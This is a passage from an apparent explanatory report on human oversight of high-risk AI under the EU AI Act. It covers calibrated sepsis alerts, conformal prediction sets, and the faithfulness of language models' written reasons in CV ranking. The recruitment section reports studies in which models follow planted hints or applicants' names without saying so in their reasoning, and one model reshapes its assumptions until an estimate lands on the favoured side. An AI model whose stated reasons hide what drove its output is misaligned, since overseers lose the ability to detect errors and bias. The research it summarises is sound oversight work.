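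This supports telling applicants "between 14,000 and 30,000 dollars" instead of "14,000 dollars", if the range is correct for the model. It does not show whether officials who see such ranges reject more wrong proposals, because an explanation that is easier to understand may also be more persuasive.

A benefits authority could test this with the "forced error" mode that AESIA already recommends against automation bias. In this mode, the provider's software deliberately produces some wrong results in a test environment, such as an amount of aid that does not fit the family's income and needs. The official has to spot the error and enter the correct range. AESIA intends the mode for testing and training staff, but the authority could also give half the officials counterfactuals with the proposals and the other half only the proposals, then count how many wrong proposals each group accepts.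 The test should include correct proposals too, because officials who become suspicious of everything would also catch more errors, but would delay payments to families entitled to them.

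## Probabilities and prediction sets in hospital alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Patients do better when treatment starts early, so many hospitals use software that keeps recalculating each patient's risk of sepsis from the electronic health record. When the risk passes a threshold, the software alerts a nurse or doctor. In the EU, this software would normally be high-risk for the same reason as the X-ray software, because it supplies information for treatment decisions. A nurse who receives an alert is the overseer and has to decide whether to leave another patient to go to this one.

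Providers offer heat maps and feature attributions to show what produced an output, but a nurse more urgently needs to know how likely the alert is to be right. Two kinds of uncertainty estimate address this. One is a probability, such as a 30 per cent risk of sepsis, and the other is a prediction set, a list of possible answers built to contain the true one at a stated rate.

### Two versions of the Epic sepsis model

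Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays (about 7 per cent). At an alert threshold of 6, the software raised alerts in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases. Only 843 of the stays with alerts (12 per cent) involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

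Epic had reported better figures. One of the researchers explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considers too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics already suspects an infection, so an alert that depends on the order comes too late to help.

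In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which combines many decision trees and which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. With a threshold that caught 60 per cent of the sepsis cases, 13 to 26 per cent of alerts were right, compared with 7 to 14 per cent for the first version. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations were using the new version, while more than 100 still used the old one.

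These results could overstate the model's performance, because the study identified sepsis partly from the cultures and antibiotics that doctors ordered, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order them. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this problem by running the second version in nine hospitals without showing clinicians the scores. The AUROC was 0.89 over 198,494 visits, so the improvement seems to be real.

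### Why a score of 60 is not a 60 per cent risk

The Epic scores run from 0 to 100 and look like percentages. Dutta and colleagues point out that a score of 60 did not mean a 60 per cent risk of sepsis. Even at the highest thresholds, which few patients reached, no more than half of the alerts were right.

A high AUROC does not prevent this misreading, because it measures only how well the model ranks sick patients above the others. Halving every score would not change the ranking or the AUROC, but a patient who had scored 60 would now score 30. The scale also differs between hospitals. In the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, the threshold that caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another. A score of 30 would have triggered an alert only at the first, and a nurse who moved between them would have to relearn the scale.

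A model's probabilities are calibrated if they match observed frequencies. Of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 30 per cent, about 30 should develop sepsis. Nobody can check this for one patient, who either develops sepsis or does not, so researchers sort many patients into groups by predicted risk and compare the average prediction in each group with what happened. A common summary is the calibration error:

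$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert o_b - p_b \rvert$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of patients in group b, N is the number of all patients, $p_b$ is the average predicted risk in the group and $o_b$ is the share who developed sepsis. Suppose a hospital finds the following:

| Group | Patients | Predicted risk | Patients with sepsis | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 800 | 2% | 8 | 1% |
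| Middle | 150 | 20% | 15 | 10% |
| High | 50 | 60% | 15 | 30% |

The calibration error is 0.8 × 1 + 0.15 × 10 + 0.05 × 30, or 3.8 percentage points, even though every prediction is twice as high as it should be. The average is small because most patients have a low risk and therefore a small error. Among the 50 patients most likely to trigger an alert, the predictions are off by 30 points.

Dutta and colleagues report a calibration error of 0.05, or 5 percentage points, for the definition of sepsis they used to train the model, and rightly describe the calibration as relatively poor. Only 2.9 per cent of visits involved sepsis by this definition, so a program that gave every patient a risk of zero would have had a smaller error, of 2.9 points. A provider should report the error among patients above the alert threshold as well as the average error.

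Providers can often repair poor calibration by using patients with known outcomes to fit a curve that converts each score into the frequency of sepsis at that score. Neural networks commonly need this step. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2017 finding by Guo and colleagues that modern networks are poorly calibrated, so their high-confidence predictions are often wrong. But a well-calibrated score can still be useless. If 5 per cent of patients develop sepsis, a program that gives everyone a risk of 5 per cent is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish patients at high risk from those at low risk.

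### How many alerts are right

A provider may state that its alert catches 80 per cent of sepsis cases and wrongly flags only 10 per cent of the other patients. A nurse could easily conclude that an alert is 80 or 90 per cent likely to be right. The answer also depends on the base rate, the share of patients who have sepsis in the first place. If it is 5 per cent, 1,000 patients divide as follows:

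| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 alerts, 40 are right, which is about 30 per cent. There are so many more patients without sepsis that a tenth of them outnumber four fifths of the sick. In general,

$$\text{share of alerts that are right} = \frac{c\,r}{c\,r + w\,(1-r)}$$

where c is the share of sick patients the alert catches, w is the share of other patients it wrongly flags and r is the base rate. The silent trial by Dutta and colleagues shows the same effect. At a threshold of 9, the model caught 82.4 per cent of sepsis cases and flagged 19.3 per cent of the other visits. With a base rate of 2.9 per cent, only 11.4 per cent of the alerts were right.

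An alert that is wrong seven times out of ten can still be useful, because it raises the estimate of the patient's risk from 5 to 30 per cent. Its value depends on what the nurse does next. If each alert leads to a short check at the bedside, 95 unnecessary checks seem acceptable for finding 40 patients. Giving antibiotics after every alert would do more good than harm only if the benefit of treating one sick patient in time outweighed the harm of treating 2.4 others unnecessarily. Dutta and colleagues likewise found a net benefit only where false alarms had minor consequences.

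The share of alerts that are correct also needs a time window. Wong and colleagues examined every score above the threshold, with a new score calculated every 15 minutes. Sepsis followed within four hours in 2 to 4 per cent of cases, and at some point during the hospital stay in 13 to 26 per cent. A nurse who reads the second figure as the patient's risk of deteriorating during the current shift greatly overestimates that risk.

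The share of correct alerts also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues compared the model with three definitions, used by American researchers, hospital regulators and public health authorities. For the same visits, these definitions gave 5,832, 2,366 and 3,881 cases, and 11.4, 6.8 and 5.9 per cent of alerts were correct. None of these figures is wrong, but a provider who gives one has to state which definition it uses.

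Nurses can also misread the lack of an alert. In the first hour, the second Epic version gives no reliable score until a blood count is available. At the University of Michigan, 30.1 per cent of sepsis cases met the criteria before then, so staff could infer nothing about these patients from the lack of an alert.

### When patients differ from the training data

Suppose the hospital with a base rate of 5 per cent prints "30 per cent of alerts are right" in its manual, and a smaller hospital with a base rate of 1 per cent copies the sentence. The software works the same way there, flagging 80 per cent of sick patients and 10 per cent of the others. Of 1,000 patients, it correctly flags 8 of the 10 who are sick and wrongly flags 99 of the 990 who are not, so only 7.5 per cent of its alerts are right. The smaller hospital's nurses would overestimate a flagged patient's risk fourfold.

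If only the base rate differs, the smaller hospital can put its own rate into the formula. Often the patients differ in other ways too, so the software catches a different share of the sick or flags a different share of the others. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the first version did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. The second version's performance also varied within a single hospital group. Dutta and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where most patients are so ill that they are harder to tell apart.

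All four health systems in the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues had tuned the model on local patients before using it, but their thresholds and shares of correct alerts still differed widely. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend that every hospital validate the model on its own patients. The provider can explain how to do this in the instructions for use, but only the hospital, as deployer, has the outcomes. A hospital that counted correct alerts separately for each type of ward could give its nurses a figure that applies to their own patients.

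### How conformal prediction builds a set

Software that always returns a single answer can seem more certain than it should. A radiologist interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained, "The software will never say that it doesn't know." Conformal prediction, developed by Vovk and colleagues, addresses this by giving a short list of answers in clear cases and a longer one in unclear cases. It works with any model, even one with badly calibrated probabilities. *Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (2026) notes that the method has seen limited use in clinical models that, like the Epic model, work with tables of patient data, so the example below is invented.

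Suppose a model estimates the probabilities of four explanations for a patient's breathlessness and low blood pressure: sepsis, pneumonia without sepsis, heart failure and a blood clot in the lung. The provider wants to produce a list of diagnoses that contains the true one 90 per cent of the time. It uses split conformal prediction, the most common form of conformal prediction, which requires a separate group of calibration patients, here 999, whose diagnoses the provider knows and whose data it did not use for training.

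For each calibration patient the provider subtracts the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis from 1. If the model gave it 0.9, the result is 0.1, and if the model gave it only 0.2, the result is 0.8. A high result means that the model did badly on this patient. The provider then sorts the 999 results from smallest to largest and takes the one at position

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = \lceil 1000 \times 0.9 \rceil = 900$$

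where n is the number of calibration patients, α is the accepted error rate of 10 per cent, and the brackets mean rounding up. The 900th smallest result is the threshold. Suppose it is 0.85.

When a new patient arrives, the software calculates the same number for each possible diagnosis and keeps those that do not exceed 0.85:

| Diagnosis | Probability from the model | 1 minus probability | In the set? |
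|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 0.48 | 0.52 | Yes |
| Pneumonia without sepsis | 0.30 | 0.70 | Yes |
| Heart failure | 0.14 | 0.86 | No |
| Blood clot in the lung | 0.08 | 0.92 | No |

The doctor sees the prediction set "sepsis or pneumonia without sepsis". For a patient with a 0.91 probability of sepsis, the set would contain only sepsis. If the four diagnoses had probabilities of 0.30, 0.27, 0.23 and 0.20, the set would contain all four and would not narrow down the diagnosis.

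The method works because the new patient resembles the 999 others. The number for the new patient's true diagnosis is therefore equally likely to fall in any of 1,000 positions among theirs. In 900 of those positions it is no higher than the threshold, so the set includes the true diagnosis. This holds regardless of the model's quality, but a poor model raises the threshold and makes the sets longer, until they list almost every diagnosis and are no longer useful.

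### What the 90 per cent covers

The guarantee is that, on average over many patients like the calibration patients, about 90 per cent of the sets contain the true diagnosis. A doctor will naturally read the figure as a probability for an individual patient, and even specialists word it this way. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) says that a set of B and D at the 95 per cent level means "the disease is either B or D with 95% probability".

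That reading can be far off for a single patient. Suppose 800 of 1,000 patients get a set with one diagnosis, which is right for 760 of them, and the other 200 get a longer set, which contains the right diagnosis for 140. The overall rate is 90 per cent, as promised, but a longer set has only a 70 per cent chance of containing the right diagnosis. A provider can check for this by comparing the rates for sets of different sizes. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, sorted 25,000 images by set size and found that the sets contained the right label between 94.6 and 97.8 per cent of the time in every size range they report, against a target of 95.

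*Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) notes that no method can guarantee the rate for each individual without assumptions about the data. A provider can guarantee it for groups chosen beforehand if it calibrates each group separately. For a sepsis alert, the most important group is the patients with sepsis. If 5 per cent of patients have it, software that always answers "no sepsis" is right 95 per cent of the time, which exceeds the 90 per cent target even though the software misses every patient with sepsis.

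Calibrating only on patients with sepsis solves this, but it requires many of them. Among 999 patients, about 50 have sepsis. For a 90 per cent guarantee, the provider uses the 46th smallest of their 50 results. A 99 per cent guarantee would require the 51st, which does not exist, so the software would have to include sepsis in every set. The provider needs at least 99 patients with sepsis, or about 2,000 patients in total, before the software can leave sepsis out of any set under a 99 per cent guarantee.

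The guarantee is also an average over the possible groups of calibration patients. It holds for a group of any size, and *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that this could encourage inexperienced clinicians to rely on groups that are too small. If many hospitals each calibrated the same model on nine patients, their sets would contain the truth 90 per cent of the time on average, but at about 13 hospitals in 100 the rate would be below 80 per cent. With 999 patients each, about 95 hospitals in 100 would have a rate between 88 and 92 per cent.

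All of this requires new patients to be interchangeable with the calibration patients. An epidemic, a new laboratory device or a move to another hospital can break this condition, and nothing on the screen would show it. The prediction sets may become longer, as they did when Zhang and colleagues distorted their images, but they are no longer guaranteed to be long enough.

### Experiments with prediction sets

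*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of the sets with 450 people. In tasks that needed no special knowledge, they identified objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, emotions in Reddit comments, or types of names in Wikipedia sentences. For each task, 50 people worked alone, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers and 50 saw a conformal set. The researchers matched the two kinds of list so that they contained the right answer equally often.

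On all three tasks, people given conformal sets were more accurate than people who worked alone or were given fixed lists of three answers. On the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1 per cent with conformal sets and 55.4 per cent with fixed lists. The sets helped most when they contained a single answer. Participants chose an answer from the set about as often as the stated guarantee justified, for instance in 95 per cent of cases when the guarantee was 94 per cent.

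The result is encouraging, but participants learned the right answer after every decision and so could find out how far to trust the sets, whereas a hospital nurse may learn it days later or never. For emotions and names, the model alone was more accurate than people with its help. For objects the model recognised poorly, such as bandages and batteries, its sets tended to make people less accurate than they were alone.

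Zhang and colleagues obtained a less favourable result with 600 participants, who labelled photographs from 1,000 categories. Some had no help, some saw the model's top answer or top ten answers with probabilities, and some saw a conformal set. On ordinary photographs, people with sets were less accurate than people with the top answers. On photographs blurred or covered with artificial snow and frost, the sets improved accuracy. The model's probabilities were well calibrated for the ordinary photographs but not for the distorted ones, which may explain the difference. The length of the sets probably mattered too, since some had more than 100 entries, while those in the first trial averaged about two.

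A hospital might therefore do better with calibrated probabilities while its patients resemble those in the calibration data, and with prediction sets when they do not. Probabilities are also easier to act on. If a doctor considers a missed case of sepsis nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, it makes sense to treat any patient whose risk of sepsis is above 10 per cent. The set "sepsis or pneumonia" does not show whether that risk is 15 or 70 per cent. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) accordingly calls a decision maker's best use of a set "underdefined".

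In further randomised trials, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues found that prediction sets improved people's accuracy more for some groups in the data than for others. Guaranteeing that the sets contain the right answer equally often for every group made the differences larger. To reach 90 per cent for a group that the model classifies less accurately, the software has to lengthen that group's sets, and people benefit less from long sets. In a hospital, older patients with several illnesses might get lists of four diagnoses while younger ones get a single answer. Cresswell and colleagues suggest making the average length of the sets equal across groups instead. This seems risky for sepsis, because the sets could omit the true diagnosis more often for the patients who are hardest to diagnose.

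### Experiments with displayed confidence

Showing probabilities affects which recommendations people accept, but does not always improve their decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which users accepted recommendations with high confidence scores more often than those with low scores. Their decisions were no better overall, because the cases with low scores were hard for them too. A nurse who learns that an alert is doubtful also needs some other way to assess the patient. The paper also cites work by Rechkemmer and Yin in which people's acceptance of advice depended more on the accuracy they had observed than on stated confidence. A line such as "22 of the last 100 alerts on this ward were right" might therefore have more effect than a percentage beside the patient's name.

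*AI, Take the Wheel* cites a 2020 study by Tschandl and colleagues in which medical diagnoses were more accurate with confidence scores than with AI advice alone. In the paper's own question-answering experiment, however, confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched their answers.

Knowing a model's overall accuracy is not enough for people to rely on it appropriately. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that the AI had been right about 76 per cent of the time. They answered 37.0 per cent of questions correctly alone and 49.8 per cent after seeing its answers. If the AI was equally accurate on these questions, they would have done much better by always accepting its answers. A hospital that shows nurses only the share of false alarms could encourage similar under-reliance.

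Two other recent experiments measured confidence and trust. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people received AI advice with an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict, or no explanation. Their confidence in their own decisions was practically the same in all three groups, but higher when the AI's certainty was high. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed outlines that software had drawn on spinal scans. When the software displayed its uncertainty, their average trust rating rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and the time per review fell from 45.2 to 38.6 seconds. The display may have sped up reviews by directing physicians to the doubtful parts of the outline or, more worryingly, they may have checked less because the software seemed more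 candid, and trust ratings cannot show which happened.

### Compared with an explanation

*Requirements on Interpretation Tools for AI Systems* (2025), a short note that has not been peer reviewed, calls for providers who supply uncertainty estimates to give evidence that, for example, 95 per cent intervals contain the true value in 95 per cent of cases. A hospital can collect such evidence routinely because it eventually learns which patients had sepsis, at least by a chosen definition. It can count how many of last month's alerts were right without access to the model. Patient outcomes don't show whether a heat map or SHAP chart was faithful to the model, so testing that requires experiments on the model itself.

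Uncertainty estimates have the opposite weakness, because they give no reason for the score. Suppose someone files another patient's blood result in the wrong record, and the software calculates a 70 per cent risk of sepsis. The probabilities may be well calibrated over thousands of patients, but this one is still worthless, and calibration cannot reveal that because it shows only how many alerts are wrong, not which ones. The nurse can discover the mistake only by learning that the blood result raised the score, or by noticing that the result does not fit the patient.

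It is unclear which kind of information clinicians use better. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, describes an experiment on strep throat in remote consultations. Average trust was 4.95 for a familiar clinical score, 4.65 for an AI system that showed its performance figures and 4.62 for one that showed the contribution of each feature. The AI's recommendations were always correct, so the experiment could not show which display helps clinicians reject a wrong recommendation.

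A sepsis alert could show a calibrated risk with the patient's latest measurements and mark those outside the normal range. The measurements would not be presented as an explanation of the score, so nobody would need to test whether they are faithful to the model. The nurse could check them against the patient, and a blood result from the wrong record would at least be visible.

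## Written reasons from language models in recruitment

A company receives 200 applications for a job as a warehouse manager. Its software passes the CVs and the job description to a language model, which ranks the applicants and returns a sentence or two of reasons for each. For the applicant in ninth place, the reasons are "solid logistics experience, but little evidence of leading a team". The recruiter, as overseer, has to decide whether to invite the top applicants or move someone up. Written reasons are easier to read than a heat map or a SHAP chart because they require no legend or knowledge of statistics.

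Recruitment software is high-risk under point 4(a) of Annex III, which covers AI systems for recruiting or selecting people, in particular those that place targeted job advertisements, analyse and filter applications, or evaluate candidates. A system that ranks CVs does the last two. A wrong ranking can exclude someone from a job for a reason unrelated to the work, and the applicant rarely finds out.

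### What providers of recruitment systems should ask themselves

In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with developers and compliance staff at a bank on 488 questions that help a provider collect evidence of compliance with the Act. They assume a system that extracts facts from CVs, scores each applicant against the job description and produces a shortlist, and that relies on another company's language model for much of this.

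Four of the questions concern Article 14(4)(c):

- Which information and tools, such as feature importance, counterfactuals or examples, help overseers interpret the output?
- How do overseers learn to interpret outputs and explanations correctly?
- Does a third-party model generate the explanations, and if so, how does the provider deal with the risk that they are unreliable?
- Which other explanation methods could the provider adopt?

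A provider can answer the questions about tools and training with a screenshot and a course outline. Under Article 13, Punzi and colleagues ask whether the information shown to the recruiter accurately reflects the process that generated the output, and how the provider verifies this. That question and the one about unreliable explanations are harder to answer. The questions have no pass mark, and Punzi and colleagues leave user studies to future work.

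The provider of the recruitment software is responsible for compliance but may know little about the language model inside it. The model's developer has to give the provider only the high-level documentation in Annex XII, while the fuller documentation in Annex XI is for the authorities. Article 25(4) calls for a written agreement about further information and technical access, but according to Punzi and colleagues the EU's AI Office has not yet published template terms for these agreements. A provider that uses a closed model therefore has to test the model's written reasons by changing the input and seeing how the output changes.

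### How a model generates its reasons

A language model generates text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At each step, it uses all the text so far to calculate a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one. This process produces both the "9" in the ranking and the word "leading" in the reasons. The software does not produce the reasons from a record of how the model arrived at the 9. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) therefore considers it unlikely that such explanations reflect genuine introspection.

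If the model generates the rank first, the reasons cannot have influenced it, and the model continues with text that suits a ninth place. If the reasons come first, they become part of the text from which the model calculates the rank and may well affect it. That text also includes the whole CV, so the applicant's name or hobbies can affect the rank without appearing in the reasons. Many recent models, known as reasoning models, also generate a long working text, called a chain of thought, before the answer. Depending on the model and the provider, the recruiter may see all of it, a summary or nothing.

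When people write about why a candidate missed a shortlist, they usually mention experience and skills. A language model trained on such text will tend to give similar reasons whatever produced the candidate's rank. Its reasons are therefore likely to be plausible, but only a test can show whether they are faithful to what produced the rank.

### Changing only the name

A simple test is to submit the same CV twice with different names. Suppose the software returns this:

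| Name on the CV | Rank | Written reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas Weber | 4 | Solid logistics experience, but little evidence of leading a team |
| Mehmet Yilmaz | 9 | Solid logistics experience, but little evidence of leading a team |

Both times, the reasons accurately describe the CV, but they cannot explain why the two applicants are ranked five places apart. A recruiter who sees only the second row has no cause for suspicion.

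One pair proves little, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. The provider has to repeat the test with many CVs. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used 24,024 pairs of CVs for each model and calculated the gap in invitations between the two groups of names:

$$\Delta = \bigl[\hat{P}(\text{yes} \mid \text{White}) - \hat{P}(\text{yes} \mid \text{Black})\bigr] \times 100$$

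Here each $\hat{P}$ is the share of CVs in the group for which the model's answer was yes.

The average gap can hide much of the effect. Suppose a provider tests 1,000 pairs. The model recommends both versions in 200 pairs, neither in 735, only the first in 40 and only the second in 25. The invitation rates are 24 and 22.5 per cent, a gap of only 1.5 points, but the decision differed between the two versions in 65 pairs. Some of these differences are random, and the provider can estimate how many by running the 1,000 CVs twice with the same names. If about 65 decisions also change between those runs, the name probably made little difference to individual applicants.

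*Bias in the Tails* (2026) used 320 American first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and gender, and added common surnames from the census. A provider in Europe would need to choose names typical of the groups in its own labour market.

Deleting the names from the CVs does not solve the problem. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) gave anonymised CVs to 18 language models. The models could infer ethnicity from the languages an applicant listed alone, and hobbies and activities helped them infer gender. The test should therefore vary such details as well as the name.

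Tan and colleagues ran each test with and without a request for reasons and found that the request may amplify bias. *From Plausible to Actionable* cites work in which asking for explanations made models' answers less accurate. If a provider tests its ranking without the reasons and then adds them for recruiters, it has in effect tested a different system from the one recruiters use.

### Sixty-three CVs without a telling reason

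Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, ran the name test on several leading models and also read the models' written reasons. The models had to decide whether to invite an applicant for interview, and every prompt included a warning against discrimination. Plain prompts produced almost no bias. When the researchers added realistic details, such as the company's name, location and culture, invitation rates differed by up to 12 per cent between groups.

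The bias consistently favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that language about diversity in one company's description caused this, but the bias remained about as large after they removed that language. In one setting the bias disappeared when they asked three commercial models to reason before deciding, and returned when they added an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of applicants. A provider therefore can't assume that a result from one prompt holds for another.

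In the settings with significant bias, neither a keyword search nor a review by another language model found any justification that mentioned race or gender. Karvonen and Marks then looked at Claude 4 Sonnet, a reasoning model that invited Black and female applicants 10 to 11 per cent more often in the scenario they chose. For the 63 CVs where the decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, none of the model's reasoning acknowledged either.

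Some of these 63 decisions may have changed by chance, and in those cases the reasoning omitted nothing. But chance does not explain a consistent difference of 10 per cent, so the reasoning must have left out a factor that affected many of the decisions. The instructions against discrimination may have contributed to the omission, since a model that has just processed a warning about race is unlikely to cite race as a reason. The study used American categories and no detailed job descriptions, so the size of the bias could be quite different in a European company.

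Karvonen and Marks suggest that chains of thought are more faithful in tasks that a model can solve only by working through the steps, such as hard calculations. Judging a CV requires no such steps, and almost any CV contains material for a reasonable-sounding decision either way. If they are right, a model's written reasons in recruitment are among the weakest evidence of how it works.

### Testing reasons with planted hints

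Most measurements of faithfulness use exam questions and work like the name test. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably influenced it. The faithfulness rate is the share of these cases in which the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues established the method in 2023. They added features to prompts, such as an answer supposedly suggested by an expert, that changed the models' answers but did not appear in their explanations. In 2025 the AI developer Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used in only 25 per cent of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. The unfaithful reasoning was longer than the faithful reasoning, so apparent thoroughness does not indicate that an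 explanation is faithful.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeats the test with 12 models whose weights are public. Faithfulness ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it depended more on model family and training method than on size. Two kinds of hint matter most for recruitment. The reasoning acknowledged an opinion stated by the user in 53.9 per cent of cases, and an earlier answer attributed to the model itself in 35.5 per cent. If a manager adds the note "met her at a trade fair, very impressive" to an application, the note could raise the applicant's rank while the reasons mention only her experience.

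In Young's study, a keyword search also found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only about 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Recruiters usually read the answer, so a provider that uses a model with a visible chain of thought could search it for references to names, ages or other irrelevant facts, even if the full text is too long for recruiters to read.

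These percentages depend heavily on the classification method. Young reports that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave faithfulness rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that stated a user's opinion, the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance. A provider that claims its reasons are "85 per cent faithful" should say how it measured this and on what kind of task.

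### Models from 2026

The problem persists in newer models. Anthropic wrote in its system cards, the reports it publishes with its models, that hint tests no longer worked because recent models hardly ever used the hints. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested this claim on 30 models, including several from 2026. All of them switched to hinted answers, though newer Claude models did so less often than older ones. The newest GPT-5.6 models were among those that followed wrong hints most often, and they rarely mentioned the hints.

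All 30 models were more likely to mention a hint they had used when it was wrong than when it was right, typically by 34 percentage points. Part of this gap arose because a model sometimes finds the right answer without the hint on a second attempt, but 19 points remained after correcting for this. Young cites a related result for DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints and fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. This pattern is somewhat helpful to overseers, who most need to know about an influence when it leads to a mistake.

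The post also casts doubt on the 2025 figure for DeepSeek-R1, which its author could not reproduce. When a recent language model judged whether each text acknowledged the hint, it rated DeepSeek-R1 as much more faithful than the 2025 figure had indicated. An older judge model gave a result close to the original. Automated software ran the experiments, and the author estimated about an 85 per cent chance that all the basic conclusions are correct.

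Many of the newest models show users only a summary of the chain of thought, which a provider cannot compare with the original. *Value Leakage* (2026) compared the two for Claude Opus 4.8. In one task, an estimate could fall on a "good" or "bad" side of a threshold. In its reasoning, the model often calculated an estimate on the bad side, then changed its assumptions until the result was on the good side. The full text was rated less faithful than the summary on this task, while the two were similar on three others. A model could rank applicants in the same way, adjusting the weight of each criterion until a particular applicant comes first. If the recruiter then saw only the final weights, they would look like a neutral standard.

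Developers' own assessments of the newest models differ. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning as a good reflection of its later behaviour, while OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's monitorability (roughly, how well others can detect what it is doing from its reasoning) fell compared with GPT-5.6 Sol. A provider that changes models therefore has to repeat the name test, even if the new model is more capable.

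### Evidence that written reasons are informative

A test that checks whether a model's stated reasons omit one particular influence can understate how useful those reasons are. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) instead measured how much a model's explanation helps a second model predict the first model's answer to a similar case. The second model predicts the answer without the explanation, then with it. If the explanation correctly describes the first model's criteria, the predictions should improve.

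The explanations improved prediction accuracy for every model in the study, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions, so a predictor that was right in 70 of 100 cases without the explanations would be right in about 80 with them. Weak models gave weaker explanations, but beyond a modest level of ability, larger models' explanations were not clearly better.

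A recruiter could benefit in the same way. If the reasons for several applicants mention a forklift licence, the recruiter can expect the model to rank other applicants lower if they don't have one, and can object if the job does not require a licence. But even with the best explanations, two thirds of the wrong predictions remained wrong. An explanation that mentions the licence can also improve the recruiter's predictions while leaving out the effect of the applicant's name on the ranking.

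Some kinds of reasons can be tested by putting them back into the model. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) asked models for explanations of this kind. For instance, a model that rejects an applicant can be asked to change the CV so that it would accept it. This counterfactual is wrong if the model also rejects the changed CV in a fresh conversation. The results depended on the model and the task, and the paper concludes that there is no reason to trust free-form explanations, which can't be tested this way. A provider could therefore have the software test a reason such as "little evidence of leading a team" by adding two years of team leadership to the CV and ranking it again. If the applicant stays in ninth place, the software should not show the recruiter that reason.

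### Confidence in words

Language models often express certainty in phrases such as "excellent match" or "may lack depth". A recruiter will treat these phrases as grades, but the way the model generates text does not ensure that "excellent" always means the same thing.

A provider can check whether such phrases are calibrated, just as a hospital can check a percentage. Suppose experienced recruiters assess 400 CVs without seeing the model's comments. They would invite 44 of the 80 applicants whom the model called an "excellent match" (55 per cent) and 60 of the 120 whom it called a "good match" (50 per cent). The two phrases therefore mean almost the same, although a reader would see a clear difference. The recruiters' opinion is an imperfect standard, but the company learns how well applicants perform in the job only if it hires them.

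There seems to be little evidence on whether such phrases are calibrated in recruitment. Young cites a finding by Kadavath and colleagues that language models can predict to a significant degree whether they will answer a question correctly. This is encouraging, but it concerns questions with a known answer, and "Is this person suitable?" has none. Numbers don't necessarily help the reader more than words, either. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes a test with questions from the American law school admission exam (LSAT). People who saw the AI's answer with probabilities were right 47.0 per cent of the time, compared with 48.5 per cent for those who saw only the answer.

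### Reading the model's internal activations

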